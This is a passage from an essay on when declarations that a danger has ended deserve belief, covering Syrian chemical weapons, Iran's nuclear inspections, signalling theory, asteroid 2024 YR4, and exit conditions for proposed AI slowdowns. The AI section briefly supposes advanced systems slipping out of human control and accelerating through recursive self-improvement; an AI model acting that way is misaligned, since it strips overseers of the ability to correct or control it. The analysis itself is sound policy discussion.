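The inspectors eventually raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved seven of them. In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had and where it had prepared those used at Ltamenah. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its voting rights.

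Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the inspectors now have information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Buried barrels at one site contained chemical warfare agent.

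That month, the inspectors found dozens of munitions and thousands of pages of documents at several undeclared sites. The munitions included bombs of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and rockets of the type used at Ghouta, the Syrian state news agency reported (Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). Syria then added another production facility, two storage facilities and a chemical used in making nerve agents to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. In early November its team identified what seems to be more equipment, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

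For a few months in 2026, a member of the Convention again held declared chemical weapons that had not yet been destroyed. The OPCW's confirmation of July 2023 was accurate when it was made, but it covered only the weapons that governments had declared by then.

Syria's declaration may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, the country's ambassador to the OPCW, said he did not believe it would ever be entirely accurate (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Part of the evidence is gone. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected stores to keep their contents from extremists. In January 2026, inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and learned that somebody had removed them, reportedly to a scrapyard, where they were destroyed (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Iraq made the same mistake in 1991, when it destroyed weapons with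 no inspector present and so lost the proof that they were gone.

Not everyone accepts even the discoveries. At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was rushing to assign blame, while China's delegate wanted the Council to close the subject quickly so that Syria could concentrate on rebuilding (UN Press' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Russia was Assad's main ally, and its objection is hard to believe now that Syria's own government has declared the weapons. China's argument is stronger, since inspections take time and money in a poor country. But if the government stopped looking with most of the suspected sites unvisited, somebody else could find any remaining weapons.

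### Iran from 2015 to 2026

The IAEA spent more than a decade investigating whether Iran had tried to build a nuclear bomb. In December 2015, a few months after Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, the agency assessed that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003 and had continued some of it afterwards. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, then closed the investigation.

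In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of documents about Iran's old nuclear programme from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA had not seen most of it before, and from 2019 its inspectors asked Iran about places the country had never declared. They found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) connected three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, to an undeclared and structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

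Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* argues that a government must account for its nuclear material even if the material is linked to a closed investigation. This is a sound answer if Iran claims that the Board settled the matter in 2015. The Board had closed an inquiry into what Iran did before 2009, but uranium used in that work could still be somewhere in the country, and Iran's safeguards agreement still required it to say where.

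On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said he could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and Grossi said a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view that spring.

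Iran responded to the vote by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, the United States joined nine days later, and the inspectors have still not seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

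After the American strikes, President Trump announced that Iran's main enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". This was roughly right about the buildings, since the three plants known to have been operating were destroyed or badly damaged. But Iran has not said what happened to the highly enriched uranium, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. By the IAEA's planning figure, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to check such material every month but has not checked this stock since the attacks began. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In the quarter before its Board met in November, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

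Iran blames the attackers. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect. He is right that the attackers interrupted the inspections, and a government that has been bombed twice has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. His argument is weaker for the six years before the first attack, when Iran failed to explain the particles. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle now prevents the inspectors from returning.

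The IAEA can no longer say much about Iran's nuclear material. It told member states that it could not provide any information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of the country's enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*. For 2025, it drew no conclusion about material at several Iranian facilities. Other governments have little to act on as a result, but the IAEA has accurately told them the limits of its knowledge.

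### How the errors compare

| Case | What the inspectors said | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1993: the declared uranium is consistent with the plant's output; no sign of remaining bombs | Nobody has found anything hidden |
| Declared chemical stockpiles | 2023: all destroyed | Syria declared more in 2026 |
| Iraq | 2003: many questions unresolved; no sign of a revived nuclear programme | Iraq had destroyed nearly all its weapons by the early 1990s |
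| Syria | 2014: declared chemicals removed; doubts about completeness | Sarin attacks in 2017; undeclared munitions in 2026 |
| Iran | 2015: no credible sign of weapons work after 2009 | Undeclared nuclear material from the older programme; no verdict possible since June 2025 |

The inspectors' own statements since 1991 have held up well, partly because they claimed so little. Politicians made the worst mistakes when they dropped the inspectors' qualifications. Kerry left out the word "declared" and turned an accurate statement about Syria into a false assurance. In 2003 American and British leaders treated gaps in Iraq's records as evidence of hidden weapons. The IAEA's 2015 assessment of Iran is harder to judge. Its main finding about weapons work has not been disproved, but the Board closed the matter before inspectors had seen the archive or visited the sites that later came under suspicion.

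The full answer often came only with a change of government or policy. South Africa's rulers decided to disclose their programme, an invasion opened Iraq's files, and rebels opened Syria's. In 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, Libya admitted that he had hidden chemical shells. While a secretive government remains in power, inspectors may be able to show that it is hiding something, but they will struggle to confirm that it has disclosed everything.

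### Who can overrule the inspectors

Inspectors report their findings, and governments decide how to respond. The IAEA's Board votes on whether a state has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the Security Council. These votes partly follow political alignments. When the Board demanded full cooperation from Iran in November 2025, China, Niger and Russia voted against and 12 members abstained, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war with Iraq without waiting for the inspectors to finish or for another Security Council vote. As permanent members, they could veto any Council resolution condemning them.

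Governments can also be more lenient than the inspectors' findings would suggest. When OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, they decided that the suspension would end once the organisation's head reported that Syria had met all the demands of July 2020. In November 2025 the members authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". The organisation's head reported in late May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of the demands, but the council restored its rights that July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). This was probably fair to a government that was helping to uncover its predecessor's crimes. But it also showed that member states can replace a condition for ending a suspension when it becomes inconvenient, and the next government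 to ask for this may deserve it less.

Most of the verdicts can be reopened because they rest on permanent treaties. The IAEA reviews its broader conclusion every year. Syria's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention continued after Assad's fall, so the new government had to correct the old one's declaration. The UN inspectorate for Iraq, by contrast, existed only under a Security Council mandate and closed when the Council ended it. Iraq joined the Convention two years later and declared the remains of its old programme, which were in two sealed bunkers north-west of Baghdad. The OPCW confirmed in 2018 that Iraq had finished destroying these remains.

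## What makes an announcement of safety worth believing?

John Kerry's assurance about Syria and the WHO's verdict on smallpox sounded equally confident, but only the WHO was right. Listeners can assess such statements in advance by asking whether the speaker would probably have said the same thing if the danger had still been there. If so, the announcement carries almost no information, even when it is true.

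### The test in numbers

How far an announcement should change someone's mind depends on two rates: how often the certifier says "over" when the danger has ended, and how often it says "over" when the danger remains (the false rate). Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the announcement = odds before × (chance of "over" if true ÷ chance of "over" if false)

If a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threat has ended, the value of an official announcement depends on how often the official body makes false ones. A body that declares the threat over 95 per cent of the time when it has ended, and 90 per cent of the time when it hasn't, would raise the listener's estimate only to about 51 per cent. If it made the declaration only 10 per cent of the time when the threat hadn't ended, the estimate would rise to about 90 per cent.

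| Says "over" when true | Says "over" when false | Belief that it is over, after "over" | Belief that it is over, after no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

The last row describes a very cautious certifier. Its all-clear is more reliable than those of the other two, but people learn little from its silence, because it usually stays silent even after the danger has passed.

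Great dangers seldom end, so an organization that declares them over rarely has a record long enough to show how often its declarations are wrong. Listeners have to judge a declaration by what the organization knows and what it stands to gain.

### When talk is enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it neither harms nor benefits the speaker directly. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability but whose employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. But if a more demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim that she is capable.

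Most officials are somewhere in between, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this case. Suppose a danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and an official wants the public to believe it is 10 points lower than it is. Exact figures are useless, because he would subtract 10, the public would add 10 back, and he would then subtract more.

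An official can still inform the public with two vague words, even if he wants people to think a danger is somewhat lower than it is. If he calls any danger up to 70 on a scale of 0 to 100 "low" and anything above that "high", the public assumes an average of 35 when it hears "low" and 85 when it hears "high". Suppose he wants people to believe a figure 10 points below the true level. When the true level is 70, he wants them to believe 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. He therefore prefers "low" below 70 and "high" above it, so he has no reason to lie. But if he wanted people to believe a figure 25 or more points too low, he would always say "low", and people would learn nothing from hearing it.

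An official with a modest interest in reassuring people can therefore be honest and still tell them little, because "low" covers most of the scale in this example. Farrell and Rabin add that it can always be rational to ignore cheap talk altogether. If the public has stopped listening, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, so the public has no reason to start listening again.

### When the speaker pays

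Leaders can also make a claim more credible in two ways, according to Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). They can sink costs, by spending money at the outset on something like mobilising troops, or tie their hands, by making a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either. Slantchev, in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), objected that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, since it also improves the chance of winning a war, and showed that bluffing is then possible.

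Small gestures seem to achieve little. In experiments, Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, found that sunk costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, but a cost that the sender could recover by keeping their promise helped even when it was low.

Officials who give up or risk something to back an announcement show that they mean it, but they may still be wrong. In the Cold War the danger lay largely in the other side's intentions, so the Soviet withdrawals were evidence about the danger itself. A health minister who promises to resign if an epidemic returns shows only that he believes it is over, and he may know no more about hidden cases than anyone else.

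### Pressures to speak early or late

A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the air in Lower Manhattan was safe to breathe. The EPA's inspector general later concluded that the agency did not have enough data for such a sweeping statement. It lacked monitoring results for several pollutants, including fine particles, and the White House had influenced what it told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA’s 9/11 Air Ratings Distorted, Report Says* quotes the inspector general's view that "the desire to reopen Wall Street" also played a part.

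According to the report, as described in the same article, outdoor air in the surrounding area was safe but indoor air was not, and the agency should have warned children, the elderly and clean-up workers. The announcement was therefore partly right, but it fails the test because an agency without the relevant measurements, under pressure to get the city working again, might well have called the air safe even if it wasn't.

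Trade creates this pressure wherever a danger closes borders or markets, as it did in Uganda in 2026. Elections can add to it, because voters like to hear that a hardship has ended. Seven weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, President Biden said that the pandemic was over, though no evidence shows that the elections prompted the remark. Public fatigue adds pressure more slowly. Once people have stopped obeying a rule, keeping it hurts officials politically and does little to protect the public, so officials are tempted to declare an end that the public has already assumed.

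Officials also have reasons to delay declaring that a threat has ended, even when it has. A programme that depends on donors may lose its budget when it announces success, a president who ends an emergency gives up the powers that came with it, and an official who waits is unlikely to be blamed for waiting. An all-clear is more believable when the speaker loses something by giving it. A finance ministry's assurance that shops can safely reopen therefore deserves less weight than the same assurance from the agency that would have to close its emergency office.

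Research on drug approval suggests that how an agency balances the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late depends on who can complain. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that the US Food and Drug Administration protects its reputation, which suffers much more if it approves a dangerous drug than if it delays a good one. In a 2002 study, he found that it approved drugs faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. Delay hurt the agency's reputation more when its victims were visible. With two colleagues, he reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a legal deadline had more safety problems later, although the agency's staff disputed the data.

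### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers who withdrew a warning about an asteroid in February 2025 were working in much better conditions than most people who declare a threat over. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city or region. Three centres calculate the risk from such objects: one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, one at the European Space Agency (ESA), and the Italian group NEODyS. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), all three soon found a chance of about 0.05 per cent that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

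The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January. At that level the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, has to warn the United Nations about any object more than 10 metres across. It did so two days later, for the first time outside an exercise. On 18 February NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent, ESA's at 2.8 and NEODyS's at 2.3. ESA halved its figure the next day after new observations from a large European telescope in Chile, and by 20 February NASA's was well below 1 per cent.

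The rise and the sudden fall had the same cause. Astronomers work out a range of places where the asteroid could be on the day, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that range that Earth takes up. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If the asteroid could cross anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, the chance is 1 per cent. Suppose better observations then shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres, with Earth still on it. The chance rises to 3 per cent, although Earth hasn't moved and neither has the asteroid's true path. When the next observations shorten the line again and leave Earth off it, the chance drops to almost nothing. (The real range has no sharp ends, so the estimate took several days to fall.)

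If the asteroid had been going to hit Earth, the estimated chance of impact would have shown the same early rise and then continued towards 100 per cent. In January Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the odds at NASA's centre, gave a 70 per cent chance that the estimate would pass 1 per cent. That was not in itself a reason to raise the estimate at once, because a probable small rise can be balanced by a less probable fall to nearly zero. His slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), also showed that the estimate could exceed 20 per cent. He warned that a significant risk might remain when the asteroid faded from view that spring, after which telescopes on the ground would not see it again until 2028.

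NASA and ESA could check each other because they worked from the same public record. Observatories send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them free of charge. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 observations from 63 stations. Observers kept some overlap between telescopes so that an error at one would show up. Three centres then used separate methods to calculate the asteroid's orbit.

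On 21 January NASA's estimate was 0.5 per cent and ESA's was 0.99. The centres held two technical meetings to find out why, comparing how each weighted particular observations and which ones it rejected. They accepted small differences, but Farnocchia's slides record an agreement that 1 per cent "should be crossed at the same time". This spared the public a confusing week in which one space agency had issued a warning and another had not. It also makes their later agreement weaker evidence, because centres that decide together which data to trust can share a mistake.

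Outsiders were free to repeat the work, and Japan's space agency used its own software and got similar, slightly lower figures. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recalculates the odds by weighting the observations differently. Such checks can expose an error in a calculation but are less good at exposing a faulty measurement, for which the overlapping telescopes were the better safeguard.

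The astronomers also passed up a chance to give an early all-clear. On 2 September 2016, a survey telescope in Arizona had photographed the part of the sky where 2024 YR4 would have been if it were on course to hit Earth. Several people searched the images and found nothing. But the asteroid would have been barely bright enough to appear, and the images did not meet the Minor Planet Center's written conditions for treating a failed search as proof of absence. The astronomers therefore did not count the images, although the asteroid was in fact not on course to hit Earth.

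After the estimate fell below 1 per cent, IAWN watched for a few more days to confirm the drop. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put the chance of impact at 0.004 per cent and reported "no significant potential" for one in the next century. The next day ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put it at 0.001 per cent. These announcements pass the test easily. If the asteroid had been heading for Earth, the same observations would have raised the estimate, and anyone with the right software could have caught an agency that pretended otherwise. An asteroid is easier to certify as safe than most threats because it cannot hide evidence or change course in response to being watched.

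The all-clear for asteroid 2024 YR4 covered only Earth. At the time, NASA gave a 1.7 per cent chance that it would hit the Moon, where an impact could throw out debris that endangers satellites. That figure rose to 4.3 per cent by June 2025, and IAWN had no instructions to monitor the lunar risk. Astronomers widely assumed they would have to wait until 2028 to learn more, but the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid in two sets of images from February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups measured its position separately and their results agreed. The asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. The new orbit also rules out an impact with Earth for the next hundred years.

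### Six criteria

A listener can seldom measure a certifier's false rate but can check for six things that affect it, or that affect whether a verdict is any use:

- A definition fixed in advance. IAWN's 1 per cent threshold existed before anyone had seen 2024 YR4. Officials who choose the test after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer they want.
- Access to evidence. The certifier must be able to look where the danger would be if it still existed. The EPA could not have detected pollutants for which it had no measurements.
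- Independence. The people who judge should not gain from either answer, which is why the WHO brought in outside commissions to check its own staff's work on smallpox.
- A second checker. If two independent bodies each have a false rate of 10 per cent and both say "over", a listener who began at even odds should be about 99 per cent sure. If the second simply repeats the first, the listener should stay at 90. Requiring both to agree also causes more delay, since each can hold up a true verdict. The political scientist Larry Heimann made a similar point about NASA in 1993, after the Challenger disaster: each extra office that can stop a launch makes an unsafe launch less likely and a needless delay more likely.
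- Power to reopen. Somebody must keep watching after the announcement and have the authority to reverse it. The asteroid centres recalculate the odds whenever new observations arrive, so they can correct an error without anyone having to admit a scandal first.
- Acceptance by those at risk. This does not make a verdict more accurate, but a verdict that they reject changes little, as when the United States and Britain went to war despite what inspectors were reporting from Iraq. People who live with a danger may also know of cases or hiding places that the certifier has missed, so their objections deserve an answer. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because a tired public may welcome a false all-clear.

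## What would count as the end of the danger from AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence has no threshold like the astronomers' 1 per cent, although several proposals to slow or stop its development depend on someone being able to tell when it is safe to continue. Supporters of these proposals mainly fear that companies will build systems far more capable than people and lose control of them, and that humanity will then die out or permanently lose power over its own future. The best-known account of what should happen after dangers on this scale have passed comes from philosophy.

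### Existential security and the long reflection

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave that account in *The Precipice* (2020). By an existential risk he means one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that nobody can end. He put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. AI with goals that conflict with human ones made up the largest part of this, at about one in ten. He wants humanity to deal with these risks first and settle its purposes afterwards:

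1. Reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".
2. Hold a long reflection, in which people work out what kind of future would be best.
3. Achieve humanity's potential by acting on the answer.

Reaching existential security involves both dealing with immediate dangers and building lasting safeguards against later ones. In the online commentary *What is existential security*, Ord compares this to fighting the latest fire and making sure fire never again poses a serious threat.

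Existential security doesn't require zero risk, which Ord calls an impossible target. But a low risk isn't good enough if it stays at the same level for ever. At 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

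(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

The risks in this series add up to no more than 10 per cent, however many centuries pass. According to the commentary, the risk would also not have to keep falling once it was low enough. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1 per cent.

Once humanity is secure, Ord writes, people can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in the essay *For A Deep Reflection*). He had in mind centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill perhaps a million. During that time people could still cure diseases and change their governments. They would put off only steps that might lock in the long-term future, such as settling other galaxies, until they were confident about them. Ord thinks waiting would sacrifice little.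 Each year about one five-billionth of the galaxies within humanity's reach recede beyond it, so waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach.

MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had described a similar sequence in a 2018 interview. His first stage was to reduce extinction risks "down basically to zero", which is stricter than Ord's condition and perhaps impossible to meet. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he presented the long reflection as an ideal that the world might only approximate. He hoped for a "morally exploratory world", in which societies try different ways of living and better ideas tend to win. He also pointed out the paradox that a society would have to lock in some of its institutions to stop people from locking in their values too early. More recently he has used the word "viatopia" for a state from which society could steer towards a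 very good future without deciding beforehand what that would be. With these revisions, the formal start of reflection matters less, but MacAskill still assumes that no catastrophe happens first.

### Who would say that the first stage is complete?

Ord's sequence puts safety first and ultimate values second, so somebody must eventually judge that humanity is safe enough to move on. Neither Ord nor MacAskill says who would make that judgment when setting out the stages. Ord recommends a strict "risk budget" for the whole future, but he doesn't give its size or name a body to manage it.

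Such a body would have a much harder job than Frank Fenner's smallpox commission, which had to establish whether a virus had spread in the previous two years. A claim of existential security covers every later century, so it is a forecast, like the Charter of Paris's statement that its signatories' relations would from then on be based on respect and cooperation.

Survival is weak evidence that the risk from AI is low. Suppose an observer thinks the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent a century. A century without a catastrophe should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 per cent to only about 52, because humanity would probably have survived either way. Anyone certifying that the danger had ended would therefore have to rely on understanding each danger and the safeguards against it.

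### Might the declaration never come?

One objection is that nobody would ever declare existential security. New technologies bring new risks, so there would always be a reason to wait, and the people in charge might not want things to change.

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the long reflection might never end. In his view, many small choices add up within decades to changes that are too difficult to reverse, so preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than the cooperation needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of debate about values and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto it.

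A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the disagreement is about values, because Hanson doesn't mind a future that contains little of what people care about now. This difference in values may explain why he sees little benefit in the reflection, but it doesn't answer his point about vetoes. Anyone who wants the reflection to produce a result has at least as much reason as Hanson to worry that it would never end.

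Ordinary emergencies give this worry some support. The polio alert has lasted twelve years, partly because it is useful to the campaign against the disease. But rulers might also declare security too early. A government or company with the most powerful AI would have a strong incentive to announce that the world was safe if it could then carry out its own plans for the future.

Ord answers that the number of new risks may be limited, because humanity may eventually reach a technological ceiling. He also argues that better institutions and a better understanding of risk would reduce many dangers at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The second argument is more useful, because people who had reached a technological ceiling would have difficulty knowing it.

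A better reply to the objection is that security can come by degrees. Ord's stages can overlap. He wants some people to work on lasting safeguards while others deal with the immediate dangers, and he says that ethical questions too urgent to wait for existential security should be studied while people are still working towards it. People would not have to finish the reflection before doing anything bold. They would need only enough confidence in their broad aim before each step that they might be unable to reverse.

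This removes the need for a single declaration, but somebody would still have to decide whether each step was safe enough. Those decisions would be easier to reach, because the certifier could look for evidence about a specific step.

AI makes it especially hard to keep safety and reflection apart. The people who build very capable systems have to decide what those systems should value and whom they should obey, the kind of question Ord leaves for the second stage. Such systems might also help people reflect much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and force many such decisions within a few years. If they are right, some of the reflection has to happen while the danger is still present, and the pressing question is when it is safe enough to build the next system.

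### Five proposals and their exit conditions

An exit condition is the stated condition under which a restriction ends. Campaigners, researchers and company executives have given AI restrictions very different ones.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then drafted a treaty to enforce such a ban and explained it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

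In July 2026, employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked the United States government in *Pacing the Frontier* to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei made his own proposals for legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Proposal | What ends the restriction | Who decides | Could anyone check the condition? |
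|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, 2023 | At least six months, during which experts develop safety protocols | AI companies, or governments if the companies would not pause | The date, yes; the protocols, through outside audits |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named | Partly, with surveys, if somebody set thresholds |
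| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence can be developed without catastrophic risk | Presumably a council led by the United States and China | Not without a further test |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not stated | Nobody named | No |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | The law would set the period; an agency could lengthen it | Mostly, with access to the company |

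### Waiting for a date

Amodei's waiting period is the easiest of these conditions to check. AI companies increasingly use their models to help build better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which Amodei fears could accelerate out of control. Under his proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

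An auditor would have to establish when training had finished, whether the new model was enough of an advance for the rule to apply, and whether staff were already using the model for research. Outsiders can't see any of this. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and called this the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

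But the end of the wait would not show that a model was safe. Health authorities chose 42 days for Ebola because people who catch it normally fall ill within 21. Nobody knows of a comparable period within which a dangerous flaw in an AI system would appear. Amodei presents the wait as a speed limit, and he would separately let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. To use that power, the government would have to judge how dangerous the model was.

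The wait might not slow AI development much either. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which would be almost as good.

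Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. They come from the same group's modelling as the four-month figure, so they do little to confirm it.

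Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated that if control were lost after six more generations of models, the waits would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland also wants a longer wait but sees some value in practising with a short one. That seems reasonable, provided nobody takes the end of the 14 days to mean that a model has been judged safe.

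The 2023 letter set only a minimum length for the pause, six months. Its signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use that time to develop shared safety protocols, but they didn't say what should happen if the protocols weren't ready. No leading company paused, so the question never arose. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

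### Conditions that somebody has to judge

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on developing superintelligence to stay in place until most scientists agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Unlike a fixed end date, the consensus requirement directly concerns safety, but it doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree.

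Surveys could supply part of the answer. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. There was no consensus on safety then. Repeating the question would show whether opinion was changing, and governments could decide in advance what result they would require before declaring the danger over.

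Even a very broad consensus could be wrong, since the scientists would be predicting how a system that nobody had built would behave. Many of them work for companies that want to build it. Public support is worth requiring because everyone would bear the risk, but it isn't evidence of safety. The two conditions are only a minimum, and the signatories did not say that the ban must end once both are met.

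The draft treaty would require states to ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations and monitor runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check how their owners used them.

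The condition for ending the ban is far less exact. Scher and colleagues want it to last as long as necessary to solve the critical problems of alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. They think this might take decades. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Both governments would presumably have to agree to end the ban, and each might suspect the other of timing the decision to its own advantage. Inspectors could tell the Council whether anyone was cheating, but that wouldn't show whether alignment had been solved.

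A ban on more capable models would also limit the evidence for lifting the ban, because researchers could not test safety methods on the systems they were worried about. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so some safety research could continue. Whether that would be enough depends on how much researchers can learn about much stronger models by studying present ones.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the means to slow AI down, so it is understandable that their letter sets no condition for ending a slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. The word "pace" has since become popular, but people don't agree much on what it means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when AIs above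 a specified level of capability are developed. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it means or how it would work.

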